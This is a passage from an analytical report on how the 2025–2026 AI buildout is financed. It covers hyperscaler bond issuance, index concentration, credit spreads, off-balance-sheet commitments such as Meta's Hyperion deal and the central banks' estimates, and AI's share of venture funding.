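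| OECD | $122bn | Nine companies, including Apple, IBM, Alibaba and Tencent | 2025 | Bonds worldwide that the companies issued themselves |
| Jackson and Liu | $194bn | Five hyperscalers | January to June 2026 | Corporate bonds, probably in all currencies |
| Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer | $132bn | Five hyperscalers | January to July 2026 | Bonds, compared with US investment-grade supply |
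| Brill | $158bn, plus about $71bn in foreign currencies | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | 2026 to late November | Bonds, with currencies shown separately |
| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | More than $680bn | Anyone borrowing for advanced computing | 2026 to October | Public deals and some private ones |
| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | More than $1.1tn | Anyone borrowing for advanced computing | Outstanding in October 2026 | Public debt |
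| J.P. Morgan, in Bloomberg | $1.2tn | 75 companies | Outstanding in October 2025 | Investment-grade bonds in dollars |

For early 2026, Jackson and Liu count $194bn of hyperscaler bonds in six months, while Vanguard counts only $132bn in seven. Brill's figures suggest that Jackson and Liu include bonds in euros, sterling and other currencies, while Vanguard counts only dollar bonds. From January to late November, Amazon sold $63bn of dollar bonds, Alphabet $45bn, and Meta and Oracle $25bn each. Those sales add up to $158bn, which is less than Jackson and Liu's total for the first half alone. Foreign-currency bonds made up almost a third of the $229bn total, and an estimate of how much US bond funds had to absorb should exclude them.

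The 2025 figures are harder to reconcile. Vanguard and Bank of America count the same five companies, yet their totals differ by $28bn. In October 2025, Meta arranged for a special-purpose vehicle to borrow $27bn for a data centre, so Bank of America may have included that deal and Vanguard may have left it out. Neither publishes a list of bonds that would confirm this. The OECD's $122bn is close to Bank of America's $121bn only by coincidence, because the OECD counts four more companies and excludes special-purpose vehicles.

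The Federal Reserve's total is several times larger mainly because it includes many more borrowers. It also counts bonds sold under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell to large institutions without registering the bonds. It leaves out private placements under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law, which companies negotiate directly with a few investors. EconoTimes cites a separate market estimate of $599bn for AI-related debt in 2026. The two counts differ in coverage, so the $599bn is not part of the $680bn, and subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

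The growth rate of hyperscalers' bond sales depends heavily on the starting year. Vanguard counts sales of $50bn in 2020, $41.7bn in 2021, $47.9bn in 2022, $17.2bn in 2023 and $20.1bn in 2024. Sales in 2025 were $93.3bn, more than four and a half times the 2024 total but only about twice the average for 2020 to 2022. Most published comparisons start in 2024, which had the second-lowest sales of these six years.

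### How borrowing raises a company's weight

A bond index gives more weight to companies that borrow more because it is meant to reflect what investors as a group own, which includes every bond a company sells. A company's profits and credit rating don't affect its weight as long as it stays investment grade.

An index fund has to hold bonds in proportion to their weight in the index. A fund with $86bn that tracks an $8.6tn index owns about 1% of every bond, so when Meta sells $30bn of bonds the fund needs to buy about $300m of them. It can pay with new savings, interest and the proceeds of maturing bonds, or sell a little of everything else. If investors lose confidence in a borrower, the price of its bonds falls, which reduces its weight. But a fall from 100 cents on the dollar to 90 cuts the weight by only about a tenth, so a company that borrows more because it is short of cash may still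 gain weight.

If the hyperscalers paid for 20% of their AI capital expenditure with investment-grade bonds, Amazon would become one of the three largest borrowers in the investment-grade index and Alphabet would rise from 67th to eighth, Torsten Slok of Apollo has calculated, according to Quartz. Until now the bond market has been slow to concentrate. The OECD finds that the 100 largest borrowers have owed about a third of the world's corporate bonds for the past 25 years.

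New borrowing could raise AI companies' share of J.P. Morgan's index by about three percentage points in a year. If the index totals $8.6tn and AI companies make up 15% of it, they owe $1.29tn. If the index then grows by $800bn over a year, after repayments, and AI companies account for half of that growth, they would owe $1.69tn of a $9.4tn index, or 18%.

The calculation assumes that bond prices don't change, that every new bond qualifies for the index and that J.P. Morgan keeps the same list of companies. The $800bn is a round number, below the $945bn of net US corporate issuance that Barclays forecast for 2026, according to Quartz. The least certain assumption is that AI companies account for half of net supply. Vontobel's figure for 2025 was 30%, though gross issuance has shifted towards AI since then.

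| AI companies' share of net supply | Share of the index after one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 17% | 20% |
| 50% | 18% | 20% | 26% |

J.P. Morgan forecasts that AI companies will make up more than 20% of its index by 2030, City AM reports. Under the same assumptions, they would reach that share by then if they accounted for a little under a third of net supply each year, close to the 2025 rate, so the forecast doesn't require the 2026 boom to continue. If they accounted for half of net supply each year, they would pass 20% in about two years.

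### Forecasts of future supply

Jackson and Liu forecast that hyperscalers could approach 10% of the US investment-grade market by 2030. This does not contradict J.P. Morgan's 20% figure, because it leaves out utilities, chip makers and Apple. They expected the five hyperscalers to issue $279bn in 2026 and between $220bn and $300bn in 2027. Quartz reports that Vontobel expects AI-related companies to issue $1.5tn over five years and grow to 15% to 20% of most corporate bond indices.

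Most forecasters had to raise their numbers during 2026 or use wide ranges. Bank of America began the year expecting the hyperscalers to issue $140bn of bonds and raised that to $175bn in March, after a large sale by Amazon. Brill counts $158bn issued in dollars by late November, which is below the revised forecast, and $229bn in all currencies, which is well above it. To reach Jackson and Liu's $279bn, the companies would have to issue another $50bn in about a month, and December is usually quiet for bond sales. Morgan Stanley forecast $400bn of US investment-grade bonds from hyperscalers and related industries, not far above the $368bn estimate that EconoTimes cites.

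The OECD's longer forecast starts from the $4.1tn of capital expenditure that analysts expected from its nine companies between 2026 and 2030. Over the previous six years, these companies had sold bonds equal to 29% of their capital expenditure. At that rate, they would issue about $240bn a year, or 9% of the average annual issuance by non-financial companies worldwide from 2020 to 2025. If they financed half of their capital expenditure with bonds, the share would be 15%.

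Those percentages are already out of date. Vanguard's charts show that by the end of July 2026, the consensus forecast was for the five hyperscalers alone to spend nearly $5.4tn over the same years. At that level of spending, the OECD's method gives about 12% of past global issuance if bonds pay for 29% of the spending, and about 20% if they pay for half. The OECD compares future borrowing with past issuance, so its percentages are not forecasts of market share. If other companies borrow more too, the hyperscalers' share of the market in 2030 will be lower than those percentages.

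Bond supply may not keep growing until 2030. Brill expects the hyperscalers' cash shortfall to be largest in 2027 and their need to borrow to start falling in 2028, if their revenue grows as analysts forecast.

### The largest deals

| Date | Borrower | Credit rating | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | BBB | $18bn |
| October 2025 | Meta | AA- | $30bn |
| November 2025 | Alphabet | AA+ | $17.5bn |
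| November 2025 | Amazon | AA- | $15bn |
| Early 2026 | Alphabet | AA+ | About $32bn in several currencies |
| By March 2026 | Amazon | AA- | About $54bn in dollars and euros |
| April 2026 | Meta | AA- | $25bn |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | BBB | $25bn |

The details of SpaceX's deal come from Neuberger Berman, and those of the other deals come from Quartz. Meta's $30bn bond sale was the largest ever by an investment-grade company for a purpose other than a takeover, according to the bank MUFG. SpaceX, a rocket company that also has an AI business, had planned to borrow $20bn but increased the amount after investors placed orders for nearly $89bn.

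SpaceX and Oracle have noticeably lower ratings than the other borrowers. A BBB rating is two steps above high yield, so if a company with that rating were downgraded by two steps, its bonds would drop out of investment-grade indices and many funds would have to sell them. Amazon and Meta could be downgraded by several steps and still remain in the indices.

Orders for bonds overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order ask for more than they want. Bankers still often present the ratio of orders to bonds on offer as a sign of demand. By Jackson and Liu's count, hyperscalers' dollar deals attracted orders of 3.5 to 4.5 times the amount on offer in the first half of 2026, and SpaceX's ratio was about 3.6. The ratio for the first surprise hyperscaler sale of the second half was only 1.4. One weak deal is thin evidence of a trend, although Jackson and Liu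 read it as a sign that heavy borrowing was reducing investors' appetite.

### What investors charge

The spread on the whole investment-grade market hardly changed in response to this borrowing or the fall in AI shares, and was still below 0.8 percentage points at the end of November 2026. Two weeks earlier, according to 樊, the Federal Reserve had found that investment-grade spreads were little changed since its spring report and below their long-run median, while high-yield spreads had risen slightly.

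The average spread for the whole market is a poor gauge of what investors think of AI companies, however. If AI companies make up 15% of an index and their spreads rise by 0.3 points while others stay the same, the index spread rises by less than 0.05 points. Spreads were also low for reasons that have little to do with default risk. The OECD analysed 6,600 dollar bonds from a global index and found that spreads had fallen by 0.97 points since 2013. Easier trading accounted for about a third of the fall, and investors had also become more willing to take risks. The part of the spread that compensates investors for expected defaults had risen slightly.

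Spreads on technology bonds widened, and by August 2026 they were above the investment-grade average after years below it, according to Jackson and Liu. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) finds a milder change, with spreads on many hyperscaler bonds rising gradually towards normal investment-grade levels by September. Different maturities probably explain much of the disagreement. MSCI looks at five-year spreads, while the hyperscalers have sold many bonds that last for decades, on which investors demand considerably wider spreads. Alphabet's 100-year sterling bond paid about 1.2 percentage points more than ten-year UK government bonds, despite the company's AA+ rating.

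Oracle's spread rose by more than 0.75 percentage points after its $18bn bond sale in September 2025, according to S&P Global data in City AM. Investors who held Oracle's existing bonds lost money, because the price of a ten-year bond falls by roughly 6% when its yield rises that much. Oracle pays the higher rate only on new borrowing. On another $18bn, an extra 0.75 points would cost it $135m a year.

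Newspapers also quote the price of credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At a price of 1%, insuring $10m of Oracle's debt costs $100,000 a year. The price for Oracle more than tripled between September 2025 and spring 2026, according to MUFG figures reported by Quartz. MSCI found that swap prices for most hyperscalers have risen even more than their bond spreads.

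Credit default swap prices can rise for reasons other than investors expecting a default. Banks limit how much they may lend to any one company and, according to MSCI, buy swaps to stay within those limits when a customer borrows more. The index of North American credit default swaps added Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in March 2026 because so many buyers wanted protection on them, even though Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating and sold no bonds that year. Few people trade swaps on single companies, so a handful of large buyers can move the price, according to the OECD. The evidence that investors see a greater risk of default is stronger for Oracle than for the others because its bond spread rose too.

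The most direct measure of AI's effect on borrowing costs would be the extra yield on a new AI bond compared with the same company's existing bonds. Brill, whose account is the latest, doesn't give that figure for November 2026, but describes bond prices falling while companies compete for investors' money. Besides higher yields, buyers wanted faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and they preferred finished data centres to building sites.

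## Counting AI obligations that bond indices leave out

A technology company can commit to twenty years of payments for a data centre without selling a bond or reporting new debt. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3tn of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that seven companies had not recorded as debt in mid-2026, nearly four times the roughly $800bn on their balance sheets. The two amounts measure different things, and about three fifths of the $3tn consists of contracts to buy chips, electricity and other supplies.

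*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the five hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure at more than $800bn, which for the first time exceeds the cash their businesses generate.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta is building Hyperion, a campus of about 2 gigawatts, in Louisiana. Meta at first owned the whole $30bn project, then passed most of the ownership and all of the borrowing to others, according to an earlier draft of *Financing the AI Buildout*.

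Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5bn and kept 20%. Their joint venture, a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet, borrowed the $27bn in October 2025 by selling bonds due in 2049 at a yield of 6.58%. Meta is the only tenant, and its rent will pay the bondholders.

The lenders wanted twenty years of rent, but Meta did not want to commit for that long to a building designed for the chips of the 2020s. They compromised on five four-year leases, starting in 2029, and Meta may leave part or all of the campus when any of them ends. If it leaves, the space goes up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum, a promise known as a residual value guarantee. For example, with a minimum of $20bn, Meta would pay $8bn if the best offer were $12bn and nothing if it were $21bn.

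The bondholders should therefore get their money back whether or not Meta stays, as long as Meta can pay. The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+, one notch below Meta's rating.

None of the $27bn appears as debt on Meta's balance sheet. US accounting rules don't require a company to record a lease before it begins, or a guarantee unless a payment is probable. Meta judges a payment not probable, according to the company filing quoted in *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* argues that one of the two liabilities is certain to arise, because Meta must either renew the lease or leave. This is slightly too strong, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold at a good price. But such a price is least likely in the circumstances that would make Meta want to leave.

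Beignet pays at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, according to the draft's estimate, and Meta bears the extra cost through higher rent. One percentage point on $27bn is $270m a year, or more than $5bn over the life of the debt. In return, Meta's reported debt stays low, which protects its credit rating and helps its shares keep the high price that investors pay for a software company. Meta also gets the right to leave every four years, which an ordinary bond would not have given it.

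### The Federal Reserve's $3tn

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* first included a section on borrowing for data centres in November 2026, after five editions without one, as Lichtenberg points out. The count of the seven companies' commitments runs to the end of June.

Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, recalculated the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18tn. The newsletter uses an AI model in its work, but it gives a public source for every figure, and its total is close to the roughly $3.07tn it reads off the Federal Reserve's chart. So its breakdown is probably about right, although the Federal Reserve has not said exactly which contracts it included.

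| Obligation | Federal Reserve | Cape Fear Advisors | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded debt | About $800bn | Not counted | On fixed dates |
| Leases not yet begun | More than $1tn | $1.14tn | After the lease starts |
| Take-or-pay and other purchase contracts | More than $2tn, including guarantees | $1.93tn | As the supplier delivers, or offers to |
| Guarantees | Included in the line above | $115bn | Only if something goes wrong |

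Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed minimum even if it uses less. A company that has agreed to buy $1bn of electricity a year but needs only half still owes $1bn.

Microsoft has the most leases that have not yet started, at $329bn. Alphabet has the largest purchase contracts, at $707bn, but these include content as well as supplies and energy, and Alphabet, which owns YouTube, buys content for reasons unrelated to AI. Nvidia has promised $279bn to its suppliers.

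Guarantees make up only about 4% of the total, but they attract the most attention because they tie strong companies to weak ones. In August 2026, after the period that the Federal Reserve's chart covers, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105bn for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is building and OpenAI is to rent. Including this guarantee raises the total from $115bn to $220bn, or about 7% of all the obligations. Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI became insolvent or failed to pay its rent. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the leases begin, then shrinks over twenty years.

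### Why these sums are not comparable with debt

The Federal Reserve warns that its figures add up payments due over many years without discounting them, so a dollar due in 2040 counts as much as a dollar due next month. By contrast, a company that borrows $10bn reports $10bn of debt and leaves out the interest it will pay in later years. Rent includes the equivalent of that interest, because the landlord has to cover the cost of the money tied up in the building.

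A 15-year lease at $1bn a year, paid at the end of each year, has a face value of $15bn. At an interest rate of 6%, the first payment is worth $943m today, because $943m invested at 6% grows to $1bn in a year. The last payment, 15 years away, is worth only $417m today. Together, the 15 payments are worth $9.7bn today.

If the lease does not begin for another two years, every payment is further away, and the present value falls to $8.6bn, or 58% of the face value.

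| Interest rate | Face value | Present value if the lease starts now | Present value if it starts in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $15bn | $11.1bn | $10.3bn |
| 6% | $15bn | $9.7bn | $8.6bn |
| 8% | $15bn | $8.6bn | $7.3bn |

If all the leases that have not begun looked like this one, the $1.14tn would have a present value of a little over $650bn at a 6% discount rate. Conversely, the Federal Reserve would count a $10bn loan at 6%, repaid in equal instalments over 15 years, as $15.4bn if it treated the loan like a lease.

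Even after discounting, the sums would not be comparable, because the obligations differ in kind. A borrower has already received and usually spent the money it owes. A tenant or buyer will get a building, chips or electricity for its payments, and if its plans change it may be able to sublet the building or resell the chips at a loss. Its exposure is then that loss, not the full price. For guarantees, the likelihood of payment matters more than the date. A $10bn guarantee with a 5% chance of costing half that amount has an expected cost of $250m.

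Adding the sums together also counts some things twice. If a hyperscaler orders chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders the components to make them, both orders may be in the $1.93tn. Meta's rent for Hyperion and its guarantee of the campus's value cover the same buildings. If Meta rented for four years and then left, it could owe some of each, and its own statement of maximum exposure adds them together. But it could not pay rent until 2049 and also pay the full guarantee in 2033. Adding Beignet's $27bn of bonds to Meta's promises would count the campus again.

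The $3tn figure covers only seven companies, so it also omits the separate commitments of OpenAI, SB Energy and other tenants and developers. It doesn't show how quickly commitments have grown either. *Financing the AI Buildout* cites Moody's research from early 2026 that put the leases missing from hyperscalers' balance sheets at $660bn. The Federal Reserve found more than $1tn by the middle of the year. The later count adds Nvidia and Broadcom, but most of the difference is probably new leases.

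### The Bank of England's $4tn

The Bank of England's estimate, published two weeks after the Federal Reserve's, puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4tn. It includes debt they have already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The Federal Reserve counts $800bn of debt separately from its $3.07tn estimate. Adding the two gives about $3.9tn, which narrows the gap between the central banks' totals from about $1tn to little more than $100bn.

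The Bank of England and Federal Reserve totals agree partly by chance, since they count different companies. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the Bank of England's six as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The list omits Nvidia and Broadcom, which the Federal Reserve includes. Nvidia's supply contracts and the two companies' guarantees come to about $310bn in the newsletter's breakdown. Without them, the Federal Reserve's $3.9tn would fall to about $3.6tn.

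The other $400bn or more in the Bank of England's estimate must come from SpaceX, backup facilities, commitments signed since June or a wider definition of leases. Leases that have already begun could explain much of it, because the Federal Reserve's lease figure excludes them and Moody's research implies that hyperscalers had about $310bn of them.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
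| Total | More than $3tn | Just over $4tn |
| Companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX |
| Recorded debt | Shown separately, about $800bn | Included |
| Leases | Only those not yet begun | Included, possibly with those already begun |
| Purchase contracts and guarantees | Included | Included, along with backup facilities |

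Adding $3tn to $4tn would be meaningless because five companies are in both counts. Both totals are upper limits, and neither central bank expects the companies to lose close to these amounts.

### Private credit, high-yield bonds and asset-backed debt

These promises support borrowing, much of it from outside the investment-grade bond market. In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers and their partners would spend about $2.9tn on data centres and equipment between 2025 and 2028. *Financing the AI Buildout* reports that the bank expected debt to cover about 40% of this, with $800bn coming from private credit, $200bn from ordinary corporate debt and $150bn from structured finance.

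That forecast was far too low for corporate bonds. The five hyperscalers sold $303bn of them in the first 18 months of the four-year period, by Jackson and Liu's count, although some of the money went on other things. The forecast for private credit is harder to check, because the loans don't trade publicly and lenders needn't publish the terms. Aldasoro and colleagues put outstanding loans at just over $200bn in January 2026, but that can't be compared directly with the forecast of $800bn of lending over four years. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that large private deals make total AI debt difficult to measure.

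High-yield bonds fund data centres whose owners have weaker credit. Estimates of 2026 AI borrowing that include them range from $570bn to $680bn, according to EconoTimes, or $200bn to $310bn more than the estimate for investment-grade bonds alone. That difference is too rough to use as an estimate of high-yield issuance, because the top of the range also includes other kinds of debt. In November 2026, 2031 bonds from the AI cloud firm CoreWeave traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%, Faisal reports. That yield was nearly three times what Beignet pays, mainly because CoreWeave has to repay these bonds from its own business, with no collateral set aside for them and no promise from Meta.

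In structured finance, an owner of several data centres can sell the right to future rents to a separate legal entity, which then sells bonds backed by those rents, known as asset-backed securities. The bonds are divided into layers. The safest layer is paid first from the rent, and the riskiest takes the first losses in return for a higher yield.

Lenders have also begun to accept chips as collateral, as they do aircraft. But an aircraft flies for decades and airlines all over the world can use it, while a new generation of chips can make the old one obsolete within a few years. Chip makers often reassure lenders by guaranteeing the chips' future value, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's report. If a start-up fails to repay a loan and its chips sell for less than the guaranteed value, the chip maker pays the difference.

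These methods put more debt on buildings than one would expect from company accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2bn, with $5.6bn going on computers and $2.6bn on the building and its power supply. If a hyperscaler pays cash for the computers and outside investors borrow three quarters of the rest, as is normal for property, debt is only 24% of the cost of the campus but 75% of the cost of the building. Beignet borrowed even more, at 90% of the value of its assets, while Meta's own debt was 25% of its capital, at book value, at the end of 2025.

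### Sharing risk or hiding it

There are good reasons to finance data centres this way. Twenty years of rent suits insurers and pension funds, and technology companies have better uses for their cash than owning property. Spreading ownership among many investors also means that none has to take on a whole $30bn project. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but most of the year's borrowing came after that.

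Companies disclose these promises in the notes to their accounts, and the newsletter rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total within three weeks of the Fed publishing it. Most of the total is for things the companies ordered for themselves, rather than support for weaker firms.

Meta kept most of the risk in Hyperion, however, and paid extra to keep the debt off its balance sheet. If the campus lost most of its value, Meta would cover the shortfall up to the guaranteed minimum. Blue Owl could lose its $2.5bn, but the bondholders would lose money mainly if Meta could not pay. S&P's A+ rating reflects Meta's backing, since a vehicle with 90% debt and one tenant would be unlikely to earn that rating on the strength of the building alone.

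Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such structures "transform rather than eliminate risk". Many of them depend on the same few tenants, and the guarantees cost most when data centres are worth least, which is probably also when the guarantors' own AI businesses are struggling. Data centres have also become less useful for spreading risk. Shares in US companies that own them used to move about half as much as the stock market, and *Financing the AI Buildout* finds that they now move about as much as the market. The draft also warns that lenders who plan to sell their loans have less reason to check them carefully. Faisal writes that Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly offered portfolios of AI-related loans to other investors. This could be sensible diversification or a sign that the banks want to get out.

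Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November 2026 that this opacity could make a sell-off worse, because investors would not know who held the risk. *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) calls for the Federal Reserve to gather better data on who has borrowed and who would bear the losses. The case that these structures hide risk is weak for Meta or Microsoft, whose commitments are public, but much stronger for the private developers, AI laboratories and credit funds on the other side of the contracts, many of which publish no accounts.

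## Measuring AI companies' share of venture funding

Private AI companies rarely publish accounts, but they usually announce how much money they raise, and data providers add up the announcements. AI companies' share of venture funding is higher than their share of the stock market or of new bonds, and it varies more. Crunchbase, which sells data on start-ups, put the venture share at about 80% worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and 64% in the third. It fell mainly because a few enormous fundraisings in the first quarter were not repeated in the third.

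### What counts as a venture deal

PitchBook, a rival of Crunchbase, publishes US figures every quarter with the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body. PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026) defines a deal as an investment in a start-up's shares by an outsider, which can be a venture fund, a rich individual or a company such as Amazon. PitchBook includes rounds that mix shares with some debt, leaves out pure loans, and counts only companies headquartered in the US.

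Crunchbase counts start-ups worldwide and includes private-equity investments in companies that have already raised venture money. KPMG's totals are also worldwide, but its data come from PitchBook. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) gives a US total of $144.9bn for the second quarter, less than $1bn from the figure that PitchBook's own reports imply.

| Quarter of 2026 | Crunchbase, worldwide | KPMG, worldwide | PitchBook, US only |
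|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300bn | $330.9bn | $267.2bn |
| Second | About $210bn | $227.4bn | About $145bn |
| Third | $159bn | $170.9bn | $87bn to $103bn |

*AI Venture Funding 2026* (Digital Applied, 2026) gives Crunchbase's total for the first quarter. Subtracting that from the half-year total in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) gives the second-quarter total. KPMG's totals are 7% to 10% higher than Crunchbase's in all three quarters, so AI's share changes if the AI amount comes from one provider and the total from another. Crunchbase's $242bn for AI in the first quarter is 81% of Crunchbase's total but only 73% of KPMG's.

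Totals also change after publication, because many deals become known only later. KPMG's *Global VC investment remains strong* (2025) put the third quarter of 2025 at $120.7bn and 7,579 deals. Three months later KPMG had raised this to $125.6bn and 9,434 deals, according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*. The number of deals rose by almost a quarter but the money by only 4%, so the added deals were mostly small. Revisions can also lower a total. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) put the last quarter of 2025 at $128.6bn, down from KPMG's first count of $138.1bn.

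### Which start-ups get the AI label

PitchBook gives each company several industry tags, one of which is "AI & machine learning". Of 15 highly valued US start-ups listed in PitchBook's second-quarter report, 13 have that tag. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Stripe, which processes payments, Rippling, which makes payroll software, and Notion, which makes a note-taking app. All the money such a company raises apparently counts as AI funding, just as the whole of Amazon counts in a stock-market basket.

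PitchBook can classify similar companies differently. Polymarket and Kalshi both run markets in which people bet on future events, but only Polymarket has the AI tag. Kalshi's status can be inferred from PitchBook's figures for the second quarter, when Kalshi was one of seven US companies that raised $1bn or more. PitchBook counts five of the seven as AI companies. Four obviously are, and the fifth must be the weapons maker Anduril, which has the tag.

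Industry totals can't be added together because a company can have several tags. PitchBook and NVCA's *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) values AI start-ups at $3.3tn and companies that sell software by subscription at $3.6tn, and it includes OpenAI in both groups. Crunchbase's industries seem to overlap too. International Business Times reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Crunchbase counted $102bn in funding for AI and at least $10bn each for aerospace, robotics, data centres, semiconductors and energy. If no company were in two groups, at most $7bn of the $159bn total would be left for all other industries, yet healthcare and biotechnology alone had raised $15.8bn a year earlier, according to Chauhan's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025).

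Deals can also gain an AI label after they are first recorded. NVCA (2026) reports that AI made up 50.9% of US deal value in 2024, or about $108bn. PitchBook's mid-2026 data show $115.8bn for the same year. The AI figure was revised up by more than the total, so PitchBook must have added the AI label to some deals it had already counted.

Providers' estimates of AI's share differ more because of the countries they cover than because of how they label companies. For the third quarter of 2025, Crunchbase estimated that AI companies raised about 46% of the $97bn in venture funding worldwide, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Hogged Q3 AI Venture Funding* (2025). PitchBook's figure for that quarter was 64%, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI delivers record share of venture deal value in third quarter* (2025). But PitchBook's figure covers only US companies, which raised 85% of the world's AI funding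 in 2025, according to data from CB Insights reported in Foley's *What's new in venture capital?* (2025). Applying that percentage to Crunchbase's numbers gives US companies $38bn of AI funding. They raised $60bn in total, so AI's share in the US would have been 63%, almost the same as PitchBook's figure.

### AI's share from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026

| Period | Provider and region | All venture funding | AI | AI's share |
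|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PitchBook, US | $166.2bn | $70.6bn | 42% |
| 2024 | PitchBook, US | $215.2bn | $115.8bn | 54% |
| 2025 | PitchBook, US | $319.2bn | $209.0bn | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | PitchBook, US | $412.7bn | $355.9bn | 86% |
| January to September 2026 | PitchBook, US | $515.8bn | About $427bn | 83% |
| Third quarter of 2025, as first published | Crunchbase, worldwide | $97bn | About $45bn | 46% |
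| First quarter of 2026 | Crunchbase, worldwide | $300bn | $242bn | 81% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Crunchbase, worldwide | $159bn | $102bn | 64% |

The nine-month US share comes from *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). It is lower than the first-half share, so AI's share in the third quarter alone must have been below 83%. Subtracting the half-year total from the nine-month total leaves $103bn for the quarter, down 29% from the second quarter. But *Rocket fuel* (Bishop, 2026) reports a 40% fall, which would make the quarter's total about $87bn. PitchBook has evidently revised its first-half figures. If AI's share of first-half funding stayed at 86% after the revision, its third-quarter share was between 65% and 69%.

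Crunchbase put AI companies' share of venture funding at 64% in the third quarter of 2026, which International Business Times reports was 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier. That implies a share of 50% in the third quarter of 2025, whereas Crunchbase first published 46%. Comparing 64% with the original 46% would therefore overstate the increase by four points.

### How four companies moved the total

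In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122bn, Anthropic $30bn, xAI $20bn and the self-driving taxi company Waymo $16bn, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*. Together they raised $188bn of the $300bn in venture funding that Crunchbase counted for the quarter.

| Companies removed | All venture funding | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300bn | $242bn | 81% |
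| OpenAI | $178bn | $120bn | 67% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $148bn | $90bn | 61% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $128bn | $70bn | 55% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo | $112bn | $54bn | 48% |

OpenAI's round alone added 14 percentage points to AI companies' share of venture funding. Excluding all four companies, AI start-ups raised nearly half of the remaining money, which is a lot for one technology but far below four fifths.

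AI's share of US funding in the first half of the year was less sensitive to excluding the four companies. Anthropic raised another $65bn in the second quarter, bringing the four companies' total to $253bn of the $412.7bn PitchBook counted. Without them, AI's share falls from 86% to 64% ($103bn of $160bn).

The third quarter had no fundraising on this scale. The largest rounds were $5bn each, raised by Databricks, a data and AI company, and Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory. A record 27 companies raised $1bn or more, about a third of the world's funding in total. If all 27 were AI companies, AI's share of the remaining money was about 46%. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) mentions a $3bn round by the tunnelling company Boring Company, which was probably one of the 27, so the true figure is a little higher. Outside the largest rounds, AI companies seem to have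 taken about half of venture funding in both quarters, although their share of all venture funding fell by 17 points.

Crunchbase's reports often single out rounds of $1bn or more, while PitchBook defines a megadeal as one of $100m or more. PitchBook's megadeals made up 87.5% of US funding in the first half of 2026, a share that Huxiu wrongly attributes to 12 deals. In the third quarter of 2025, 18 companies took a third of the world's venture funding, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A year later, 27 companies took a third of a much larger total.

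### Deal counts and other sectors

AI companies made up 43% of US venture deals in both 2025 and the first half of 2026. Their share of the money invested rose from 65% to 86% between the two periods entirely because their deals got larger.

Late reporting makes it hard to tell whether the total number of deals is falling. Dominguez reports a 23% drop worldwide over the first nine months of 2026. KPMG counted 8,341 deals in the third quarter, 12% fewer than its revised count for the same quarter of 2025 but 10% more than its original count for that quarter. A fair comparison uses two first estimates or two revised ones, so Dominguez's 23% drop may shrink as late deals are added. PitchBook tries to correct for this by estimating how many deals it has yet to learn of. Its corrected estimate for the US, 9,646 deals in six months, is well ahead of the 2025 pace. AI companies' 3,258 deals were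 43% of the uncorrected total, which implies about 7,500 deals, slightly behind the 2025 pace.

Since 2023, start-ups outside AI have received a smaller share of US venture funding, but the amount they raise has not fallen much. That amount is PitchBook's total minus the funding that went to AI companies.

| Period | Raised by US start-ups outside AI | Share of US venture funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $237bn | 66% |
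| 2022 | $153bn | 64% |
| 2023 | $96bn | 58% |
| 2024 | $99bn | 46% |
| 2025 | $110bn | 35% |
| First half of 2026 | $57bn | 14% |

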